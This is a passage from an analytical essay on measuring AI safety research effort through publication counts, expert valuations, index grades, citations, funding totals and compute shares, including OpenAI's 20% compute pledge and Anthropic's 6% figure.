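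If that is right, the safety share of a company's publications reflects its secrecy more than its safety research. For example, a company with 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, might publish 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the 90 capability projects. Safety would then make up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If the company did exactly the same research the next year but relaxed its rules and published 18 of the capability projects, the safety share of its publications would fall to 31%, and someone who counted papers would conclude that it had cut its commitment to safety by a third.

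## Judging finished work: expert comparisons, grades and citations

A paper count gives a forum post with a half-finished idea the same weight as a result that others build on for years. In the hypothetical example of agendas A and B, B's 2 papers a year would match A's 16 if each of B's were worth eight of A's. The obvious fix is to weight each paper by its quality, which requires someone to estimate the weights. The most direct way to get these estimates is to ask researchers.

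### From pairs of papers to one scale

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers connected with effective altruism to compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on a web forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Using an app, each researcher compared two works at a time and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Sempere hoped to turn the pooled estimates into a unit of research value that forecasters could use to predict how the group would rate new projects.

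The app sorted the works as it went along, so a judge needed at most about 45 comparisons instead of all 105 possible pairs. Sorting also ruled out circular rankings, in which someone prefers the first work to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. It didn't make the multiples consistent, however. Suppose a judge compares three papers, P, Q and R, and says that:

- Q is 4 times as valuable as P
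- R is 10 times as valuable as Q
- R is 10 times as valuable as P

P is the reference paper and has a value of 1. The judge said that Q is worth 4 times as much as P, and that R is worth 10 times as much as P and 10 times as much as Q. R therefore has a value of 10 if we compare it with P directly, but 4 × 10 = 40 if we go through Q. Sempere's method takes the geometric mean, √(10 × 40) = 20, which makes R worth 5 times as much as Q, although the judge said 10. One reader suggested choosing the values that best fit all the answers on a logarithmic scale, which would give Q about 2.5 and R about 16. With either method, the final values hide the inconsistency in the judge's answers.

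The real inconsistencies were larger. Misha Yagudin, who later co-wrote the assessment of AI Safety Camp, valued one work at 33 times another when he compared them directly, but multiplying his answers along a chain of comparisons linking the two gave 400 times. Gavin Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair his answers gave a ratio of 10 by one chain and 50,000 by another.

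The judges largely agreed on how to rank the works but not on how much they differed in value. Fin Moorhouse rated the best work about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion. Leech defended ratios that large in the comments by comparing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, with a short wiki entry. By Leech's guesses, the book has 100,000 times as many readers, bears on an issue 1,000 times as important, and makes 1,000 times as many new points, which multiplies to a factor of 100 billion. If each of the three guesses were ten times too high, the product would be a thousand times too high. Another reader pointed to an argument that charities within a single field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

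The judges spent only an hour or two each, and some weren't sure what "value" meant, so a more careful exercise might bring their answers closer together. Sempere had expected consistent estimates but ended up doubting that even the pooled ones were close to the truth.

The order is more useful than the multiples for improving a paper count. With multiples like Leech's, the best paper would account for nearly the whole total, and its agenda would appear to receive almost all the effort. A panel could instead decide only which papers are substantive enough to count, which relies on the part of the judgement that people agree on. If half of A's papers passed and both of B's did, A's lead would shrink from 8:1 to 4:1. This method is crude, but a second panel would be much less likely to overturn its result.

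### Two methods, nine grants and one discussion

Leech proposed that judges discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the works again. Sempere tried this on nine grants in a second test, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). At least four of the six judges had taken part in the first experiment. This time the judges gave ranges that they were 90% sure of. Most used both a version of the app and a second method, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

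Five judges used both methods on all nine grants, which makes 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of those pairs, the judge's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. One judge accounted for six of the 19 and another for only one, so some judges were much more consistent than others. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow.

After an hour of discussion, the judges' ranges mostly overlapped, but some were so wide that overlap means little. For one grant, a judge's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and another's ran from −16 to 54, which allows for the grant having done harm. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, since the judges may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. They were also friends or colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and such a group can share blind spots. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* made a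 similar complaint about its respondents, who valued a 5% improvement in US AI policy about as highly as 13 more technical AI academics. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought this massively overrated the alignment community compared with the US government.

A panel may have little to rely on besides expert opinion. In *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, Ruby (2024) argues that it is better to recognise good research by seeing that it works, but that we can't do this for research on aligning superintelligent systems. That leaves the opinion of researchers whom other researchers respect, which Ruby calls "eigen-evaluation".

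The grants also show how much value can differ from effort. Many judges attributed most of the value to a single grant. One judge attributed 71% of the value to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, which received less than 11% of the money. Using that judge's values to estimate effort would overstate the Oxford project's share more than sixfold.

Time is not the main obstacle to judging more work this way. Sempere estimates that the exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. If papers took as long, judging the 744 safety papers that three big conferences accepted in 2025 would take 1,900 to 3,600 hours, or one to two years of full-time work for one person.

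For important decisions, Sempere now prefers to spell out each step by which a project might help. In his example for the Oxford group, there is a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it. The group's work then raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Sempere gives the product as 0.081%, but multiplying the three probabilities by the five-point increase gives 0.162%. He apparently also multiplied by the initial 50%. His estimate rose to 0.52% when he replaced the numbers with ranges. This method is not very precise either, but readers can check its steps for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare statement that one paper is worth 33 of another.

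### What a company's grade says about its research

Letter grades avoid the false precision of multiples. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects the evidence, and seven outside experts grade the companies in the domains they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six results.

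Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain and has no grade of its own. The other three are the company's strategy for very powerful AI, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for outside researchers. The evidence for technical safety research is a list of publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for his site AI Lab Watch, and the institute extended it to May 2026. The grading sheet links to the list and gives the number of publications per company and year, but it doesn't rate individual papers, so the quality grade itself relies partly on a paper count.

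| | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Existential Safety grade | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 28 | D+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 9 | F | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | F | 0.87 |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | 0 each | F | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The grades follow the publication counts only loosely. OpenAI gets the same D+ as Anthropic with 61% as many publications, and a better grade than Google DeepMind, which has 12 more than OpenAI. Meta has nine publications and gets an F, as does Mistral, which has none. This makes sense because the grading scale requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards for an A in this domain, and a basic strategy for a C. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the top three companies, which scored above the rest only because of their research and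 their support for outsiders.

If reviewers weighted all four indicators equally, technical research would determine a quarter of one domain's grade and a twenty-fourth of the overall score. A company whose research improved by a full letter would gain about 0.04 points overall, a small fraction of the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. A large increase in research effort could therefore easily leave the overall grade unchanged. Converting scores to letters adds more noise. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the index's table but as a C+ in its text, because it falls just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

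A reviewer's opinion of an agenda can also affect the grade. One reviewer objected to interpretability as a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". That may be a fair criticism, but this reviewer would give a company little credit for the size of its effort even if it put hundreds of people into interpretability. The same circularity arises when the Center for AI Safety weights its research years by relevance.

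The panel also can't judge work it can't see. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, including Mistral, which came last. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral said the framework didn't suit its way of developing models. So a zero in the table doesn't mean that a company does no safety research.

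Readers can learn from a grade whether a company has shown the public enough to satisfy a panel of experts, but they can learn very little about how much effort the company puts into safety. The standards don't vary with company size, so a company with 100 safety researchers could earn the same grade whether it had 500 employees or 50,000.

### Citations and the size of the audience

Citation counts don't require a panel, since researchers produce them as a by-product of writing papers. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected them for research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did), partly to help donors assess organisations. They tried to cover all formal research that safety organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 items, and included about 570 others, such as blog posts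 and older papers. They divided credit for each paper and its citations equally among the organisations that had supported it.

Riedel and Deibel warned that citations measure, at best, how much discussion a paper gets, and that the most discussed topics on Twitter aren't the most important ones either. A paper may get many citations because it offers a convenient dataset, came first, or is widely thought to be wrong.

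Counting citations also makes the boundary of the field matter more. The two compilers noticed that borderline papers, for example on autonomous vehicles, have a wider audience and can dominate the rankings. If an agenda has ten papers with 20 citations each, adding one borderline paper with 1,000 citations raises its paper count by 10% but multiplies its citation count by six. In the discussion of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the compilers called some papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks very borderline because they would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI, not because of their quality.

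Comparing agendas by citations is harder still, because the average number of citations depends on how long the reference lists are and how fast the agenda is growing. The number of safety papers at the three big conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. If each 2025 paper cited five from 2024, the 2024 papers would average ten citations each, compared with five if the field hadn't grown. An agenda that doubles in a year would therefore look twice as influential per paper as one that hasn't grown, even if its papers are no better. Citation counts also understate the influence of theorists who publish on forums, because other posts usually link to their work instead of formally citing it.

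The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, which is a sensible way to compare two papers. If interpretability papers average 40 citations after two years and papers on the mathematics of agency average 4, an interpretability paper with 60 citations scores 1.5 and a theory paper with 12 scores 3.

It doesn't work for comparing the total output of two agendas, however. If the reference group for each paper is its own agenda, the average score in every agenda is exactly 1. The scores of A's 16 papers then add up to 16 and those of B's 2 papers to 2, which are just the paper counts. If the reference group is all of machine learning, the totals differ from the paper counts, but they also reflect the differences in audience and citation habits that the correction was supposed to remove. A reference group between those two sizes has to come from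 a list of categories, and people disagree about the categories. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, for example, wanted to split adversarial robustness into several kinds of attack, which would change the average, and therefore the score, for many of its papers.

### Higher safety scores from more capable models

A panel might give a paper a high weight because its method raises a model's score on a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether such scores measure safety by comparing dozens of models' safety benchmark scores with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. This makes it possible to present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety, which is what the title refers to.

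Suppose each new generation of models gains 12 points on a safety benchmark without any special effort. A company then announces a new safety method together with its next model, which gains 15 points. Only about 3 of those points are likely to come from the method. Training the same model with and without the method would measure its actual effect.

The other 12 points would have come without any alignment researchers, so they are not evidence of alignment effort. They may still have value, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a dangerous request. *Safetywashing* proposes to define safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capability. That would make it easier to decide which outputs to count, but a strict version would exclude work that makes models both safer and more useful, as much post-training does.

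Safety benchmarks are still widely used. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks. The institute now advises treating the scores as a floor, and it has added indicators for real incidents and military use. Its reviewers noted that companies with strong scores had also released products that allegedly caused serious harm. One reviewer found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than expected, although the company has only four publications on the institute's list. Either general capability or unpublished safety work could explain this.

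### Counting results instead of hours

Unlike hours and dollars, outputs can show whether research succeeded. If B's five senior researchers spend a year on an approach that fails, their headcount and budget look the same as if they had solved the problem. A funder deciding whether to support them again needs to know which happened. Weighting by quality also removes the incentive to split one finding into three papers, because each would count for only a third as much.

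Researchers can also game the figures by citing their friends, and companies can do so by training models for the benchmarks reviewers rely on. Judges may also favour their own work without meaning to. In Sempere's first experiment, Linch Zhang rated one of his own posts well above the other judges' ratings, but he rated another lower than most of them did.

Weighting can't account for papers that nobody outside a company has seen. Delay is almost as serious a problem. Sempere chose grants from 2018 because four years had produced some evidence of how they turned out, but funders have to decide about agendas as they are now. The data are also worst for the most recent year. Riedel and Deibel found an unexplained drop in technical papers in 2020 and suspected that some organisations hadn't yet listed their latest work.

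Luck may be the hardest to correct for. Zhang said he had little intuition for the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of that impact depends on whether very specific chains of events occur, such as one report changing one funder's decision. Suppose each paper has a 1% chance of being a hit worth 1,000 ordinary papers. In 85% of years, none of A's 16 papers would be a hit, and A's weighted total would be 16. In a year with one hit, the total would be 1,015, about 63 times as much, even though the same people worked the same hours. Averaging over several years would help, but it takes 69 papers to have an even chance of at least one hit. Writing that many would take A more than four years and B more than 34.

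## Counting dollars: grants, company budgets and spending divided by wages

Funders can't wait years to learn which papers were valuable. Dollar figures are available earlier because someone has to approve the money before the work begins. Dollars also put people and chips on one scale, and funders make their decisions in dollars. Someone with $1 million to give will want to know how many millions each agenda already has.

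### From 13 funders to $566 million

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete list of philanthropic funding. Manifund, itself a small funder, draws on grant databases, job advertisements and private messages, and says the numbers are often best guesses. The 1 November edition covers 13 funders, whose figures add up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

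| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
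| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

For comparison, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $40 million for 2019 and $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. Manifund reached the $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants, $324 million from a fund for transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a lower figure, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the community). The public lists probably include grants outside those areas, but they also omit some of the largest recent grants. The lists also change. Within two weeks, the 2025 figure for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97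 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The 2026 column is even less certain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Longview would give about $350 million in 2026, by doubling a half-year rise in its total giving from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition's estimate is $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By November it had not published a list of those grants.

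The total counts some money twice, because funders also give to each other. But even if every dollar that Manifund and the training organisation BlueDot Impact give away came from funders in other rows, the 2026 total would fall by only 1%.

A bigger problem is that none of these totals isolates technical research. Manifund's total includes policy work and AI welfare, and Coefficient Giving doesn't separate research from security and fieldbuilding. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of $409 million lowers the 2025 total to about $510 million. Technical research probably received well under that, but the published figures don't show how much less. For 2026, commitments to technical research come to at least $240 million, based on three grants Coefficient Giving names: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research; more than $70 million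 for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Government totals have the same problem. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the UK's AI Security Institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its US equivalent gets $10 million a year. The two British figures are consistent if the £240 million covers between three and four years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that exchange rate, the UK institute's annual budget is about $89 million.

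Much of this pays for testing models before their release. The clearest figure for alignment research alone is the £27 million ($36 million) that the AI Security Institute reports for its Alignment Project, which has made 60 grants. That money is partly private, since the project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, as well as the Canadian government's safety institute. Schmidt Sciences is also in Manifund's table, and the backers don't publish their individual shares, so outsiders can't remove the overlap.

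### Why company spending is missing

AI companies may well spend more on safety research than all these funders together, but they don't publish the amount. Dickens, who reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities, writes that companies invest "a significant amount" in it, but gives no figure. He also says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research compared with policy. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives one of the few public numbers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners supported a fund of just over $10 million, which they set up in 2023. The fund makes grants, so its size doesn't show how much the companies spend on their own research.

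A rough guess at the total salaries of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies is $159 million a year before equity, assuming they all earned $425,000, the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised range.

Compute spending on safety is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Each percentage point of that spending that goes to safety research adds about $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. Estimates of 1% and 3% for the safety share would therefore differ by about $800 million a year for one company, which is more than the philanthropic total for 2025.

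The companies may not know how much they spend on safety either, because safety work uses the same chips and staff as their products. They would have to decide how to divide the shared costs before they could publish a figure.

### Pay, free chips and unspent grants

Even an accurate total would not show how much research the money buys. The Center for AI Safety's model budgets $50,000 a year for a PhD student. Schmidt Sciences offers $160,000 to fellows at its AI institute, according to Manifund. Anthropic's midpoint of $425,000, before equity, is 8.5 times the student's cost. Part of the gap reflects experience, but employers also pay similar people different amounts. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but says the organisation won't match the equity at frontier companies.

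A researcher who moves from a university to a company can thus add several hundred thousand dollars to the field's spending without doing any more research. The same happens if a nonprofit raises salaries to keep its staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider such raises, along with larger compute budgets. Manifund's philanthropic total grows 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026, while McAleese's fitted curve for technical safety staff rises by 21% a year. If staff at the funded organisations grew at that rate, funding per person would rise 2.7-fold. Some of the extra money would go to chips and some to higher salaries, and some is meant for later years.

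Donated compute also distorts the totals. In October 2026, NVIDIA announced a compute donation "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. NVIDIA makes the chips and set the value itself. At Sarı's median price of $5.45 per chip-hour, $50 million a year buys 9.2 million chip-hours, but at the October 2024 price of $2.12 it would buy 23.6 million. The recipients can't use any of the donation to hire people. Manifund mentions the pledge but leaves it out of its table. That is defensible, but it makes a lab with donated chips look smaller than one that rents them.

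Model credits are even harder to price. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of the British budget, mentions up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a biosecurity programme. If the companies charge customers twice what it costs to run their models, £200 million in credits costs them £100 million. A safety team inside an AI company may pay an internal price for compute, or nothing.

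The amount announced for a grant can also differ from the amount spent. Resolution's $160 million consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs. The $108 million includes a small budget for grants to others, which could be counted again in their accounts. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry, received a $68 million renewal over three years. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. Counting announcements would therefore credit Epoch AI with three times as much money in 2026 as counting receipts.

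The gap between grants approved and money paid out can be wider for new funders. Manifund cites a September report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grants across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money doesn't seem to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

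Commitments also vary widely from month to month. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, but the grantees can't have begun twelve times as much research that month as in an average month of 2025. New organisations first have to hire people, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. To measure effort, a funder should ask grantees what they spent during the year, count donated compute separately, and leave out money the grantees passed on.

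### $1 million in three settings

Suppose a university group, a nonprofit and an AI company each spend $1 million in a year on the same agenda. The pay rates below are those just given. The split between pay and compute is invented, and so is the company's chip price, which is set at half the rental price.

| | University | Nonprofit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per researcher | $50,000 | $160,000 | $425,000 |
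| Researchers | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Total pay | $800,000 | $640,000 | $425,000 |
| Compute budget | $200,000 | $360,000 | $575,000 |
| Price per chip-hour | $5.45 | $5.45 | $2.73 |
| Chip-hours | 37,000 | 66,000 | 211,000 |

The university employs 16 people for the price of the company's one, but the company's researcher has about 92 times as many chip-hours as each student. The university's million would probably achieve the most on a project that needs many people to read transcripts and label failures, while the company's might be the only budget that could support retraining a large model several times.

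If a chip maker then gives the university 100,000 chip-hours, the university's compute nearly quadruples. Its spending stays at $1 million, or rises to $1.55 million if someone counts the gift at market price.

### Dividing by the wage

Economists who study research over many decades face a milder version of this problem, because wages rise and the same budget pays for fewer people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research input as the number of effective researchers:

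effective researchers = research spending ÷ wage of a skilled worker

The OECD interprets spending divided by wages as the number of scientists the budget could employ if it paid for nothing else. This differs from a headcount because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues use the measure to argue that each researcher yields less progress than before, but a study of American patents featured in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) disputes this interpretation.

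Dividing spending by wages works well for its intended purpose. If a field's budget and skilled wages both double over 20 years, the number of effective researchers stays the same. Without the correction, research effort would seem to have doubled.

Dividing spending by wages helps much less in comparing the three settings. Each spends $1,000,000, so at a common wage of $160,000 each has $1,000,000 ÷ $160,000 = 6.25 effective researchers, and the three remain equal. For any two agendas in the same year, dividing by a common wage changes the unit but not the ratio between them.

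We could instead divide by what each employer pays. The university then has 20 effective researchers, the nonprofit 6.25 and the company 2.4. The better method depends on why pay differs. If the company's researcher gets 8.5 times as much as a student because they accomplish 8.5 times as much, the common wage is right, and pay is a quality weight set by the market. If the company just has more money, dividing by its own wage is more accurate. In the surveys of employers and community leaders, respondents usually valued a senior hire at four or five junior ones. If they are right, the true figure would lie between the two versions.

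### Where the correction fails for AI

Dividing spending by wages also counts money spent on chips as if it paid for researchers. At the common wage, the company's single researcher counts as 2.7 effective researchers and the chips count as another 3.6. A critic on the blog Nintil raised a similar worry about the semiconductor industry, where much research spending plausibly goes to capital equipment, but noted that the economists address this case too.

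The problem is hard to dismiss for AI because chip prices change much faster than wages. The invented agenda B has five senior researchers and uses 3.5 million chip-hours. Dividing its $21.2 million budget by a wage of $425,000 gives 50 effective researchers, 45 of them from spending on chips. At October 2024 chip prices, the same people and chips would have counted as 22. Measured research effort would have more than doubled only because chip rental prices rose.

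Competition for staff can also change the count when the research hasn't changed. Suppose a rival's job offers force B's employer to double its researchers' pay to $850,000 each, while their work and their chips stay the same. B's budget rises to $23.3 million. If we keep dividing by the old wage of $425,000, B grows from 50 effective researchers to 55. If we divide by the new wage, it shrinks to 27, because each dollar spent on chips now counts for half as many people.

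Bloom and colleagues' approach is safer for an entire economy, where one company's bidding war hardly moves the average wage of skilled workers. In AI safety, a few companies compete for a small group of people, and equity makes their pay hard to observe. If a company's share price doubles after it has granted shares to an employee, an accountant who uses their value on the day of the grant would say the company's safety research has not become more expensive, but the employee would now need a much larger offer to leave.

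A better correction would divide pay by the going rate for researchers of similar experience, and compute spending by the price of a chip-hour. For B, this gives five researchers and 3.5 million chip-hours at any price level. But it loses the single scale that made dollars attractive. Combining the two numbers requires knowing how well chips can replace people in that particular agenda, which we can't learn from prices alone.

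### A third of the budget

Dollar measures are most influential when they are used as spending targets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It described this share as comparable to the funding for AI capabilities. With one-third going to safety and ethical use, the two would be equal only if another third went to something else. Otherwise, capabilities would get twice as much. The paper's evidence that safety is neglected was an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern it, so it used a share of papers to justify a share of spending.

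One advantage of a share over a fixed sum is that wages largely cancel out if safety and capability researchers earn the same. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety spending. Bengio and colleagues include work on oversight, robustness and interpretability, but also methods for reducing bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment, and tools to defend against AI-enabled influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks. Most of this work is worth funding, but companies already do a good deal of it for commercial reasons.

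A hypothetical company with an AI research budget of $3 billion spends $100 million on alignment and interpretability, $200 million on testing and robustness, $300 million on defences against cyberattacks, and $400 million on post-training that makes its models more reliable and less biased. On the narrowest definition, it spends about 3% of its budget on safety. If everything on the list counts, it spends a third and can announce that it has met the target without changing its spending.

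techUK puts the AI package in Britain's autumn 2026 budget at more than £700 million, of which more than £415 million, or about 59%, is for AI security. That looks like nearly twice the share the proposal requires, though it isn't a strict test because not all of the package is for research. The security money includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a cyber shield and £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities. Much of this could count as "resilience" on Bengio and colleagues' list. The AI Security Institute's £120 million is only 17% of the package, and an unknown part of that goes to alignment research.

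The denominator, research spending, is also open to argument. If the invented company reclassifies $1.5 billion of training runs as the cost of making a product, its research budget halves to $1.5 billion and the required safety spending falls from $1 billion to $500 million. An auditor could check a one-third rule only if the rule listed what counts as safety and what counts as research, and the company had agreed to both lists before drawing up its budget.

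## Counting compute: OpenAI's 20% pledge and Anthropic's 6% figure

A dollar budget can rise just because chips cost more, so compute may be a better measure of what an AI company puts into safety research. Only the companies have the records, and two of them have given a percentage. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligent systems, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that safety work took about 6% of its research compute. The two percentages have different denominators and cover different periods, so OpenAI's promise was not necessarily the larger amount, and on one reading it was the smaller.

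### Three ways to keep OpenAI's promise

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) cites a source familiar with the team who said there were never any clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 to 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

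The ambiguity arises because secured compute is a stock of chips, while research uses chips over time. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips in July 2023. It could give the team the use of 20 chips for four years, which makes 80 chip-years. Or it could give the team a fifth of the 100 chip-years that its stock provides in one year, and spread those 20 chip-years over the four years at 5 a year. It could also delay most of the 20, providing 2 chip-years in each of the first three years and 14 in the last.

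If the company's stock of chips doubles every year, these schedules give the team the following shares of its current compute:

| Year | Company's chips | 20 chip-years every year | 5 chip-years every year | 2, 2, 2, then 14 chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| All four | 1,500 chip-years | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

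Even under the most generous schedule, the share of current compute falls from 20% to 2.5%. Many people took the promise to mean 20% of whatever compute OpenAI had at any given time, which would have come to 300 chip-years, compared with 80 or 20. Faster growth widens the gap. If the company tripled its chips every year, 20 chips would be only 0.7% of its stock in the fourth year.

As its compute grows, a company can also meet the pledge with a smaller share of it by waiting. A company that gave the team nothing for three years could supply all 20 chip-years in the fourth with 2.5% of its compute, but the researchers would have lost three years of experiments. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on this reading it is still too early to say that OpenAI has broken its promise.

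### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute budget never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. The sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

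There is good evidence that the team was short of compute. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed only about when the problem began. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, while another said the team had it from the start.

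It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. If the team was owed 20 of our 100 chips every year and got far fewer, it did, but if the team was owed 5, it might have received its full share without ever coming close to 20. Kahn doesn't report how much the team got, so we can't tell. OpenAI sets a compute budget every quarter, so it has the figure and could easily have settled the question.

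OpenAI gave another defence in a 2024 letter to US senators, writing that the commitment had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". This is partly fair, because the original announcement called the new team OpenAI's chief bet and said that many teams would contribute. But the letter broadened the subject from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general, and replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period".

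The wider purpose could matter more than the arithmetic above. Suppose the Superalignment team had 2 of the 100 chips, and another 18 ran safety tests on new products and filtered customers' messages. OpenAI would then have met a 20% target for safety in general that year, but only a tenth of that compute would have gone to the problem it had announced.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's figure has a clearer denominator and a date. On 17 September 2026, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment,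 interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of this work.

Much research advances both safety and capability. Anthropic counted compute that served both equally as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The more research serves both equally, the more this rule lowers the safety figure. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 go mainly to safety, 10 serve both equally and 84 go mainly to capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11%, and counting it all as safety would give 16%.

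The rule can also overcount safety research, though. If Anthropic counts a project that is 60% safety and 40% capability entirely as safety, some of the 6 units are capability research. Whether this outweighs the safety benefits of the other 94 units depends on the projects, and a single percentage can't show it.

Compute also understates safety research that relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Anthropic acknowledges this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If 15% of a company's researchers worked on safety and each used 40% as much compute as a colleague in capability research, safety would get less than 7% of the compute. So we can't infer from the 6% figure that about one in 17 of Anthropic's researchers works on safety.

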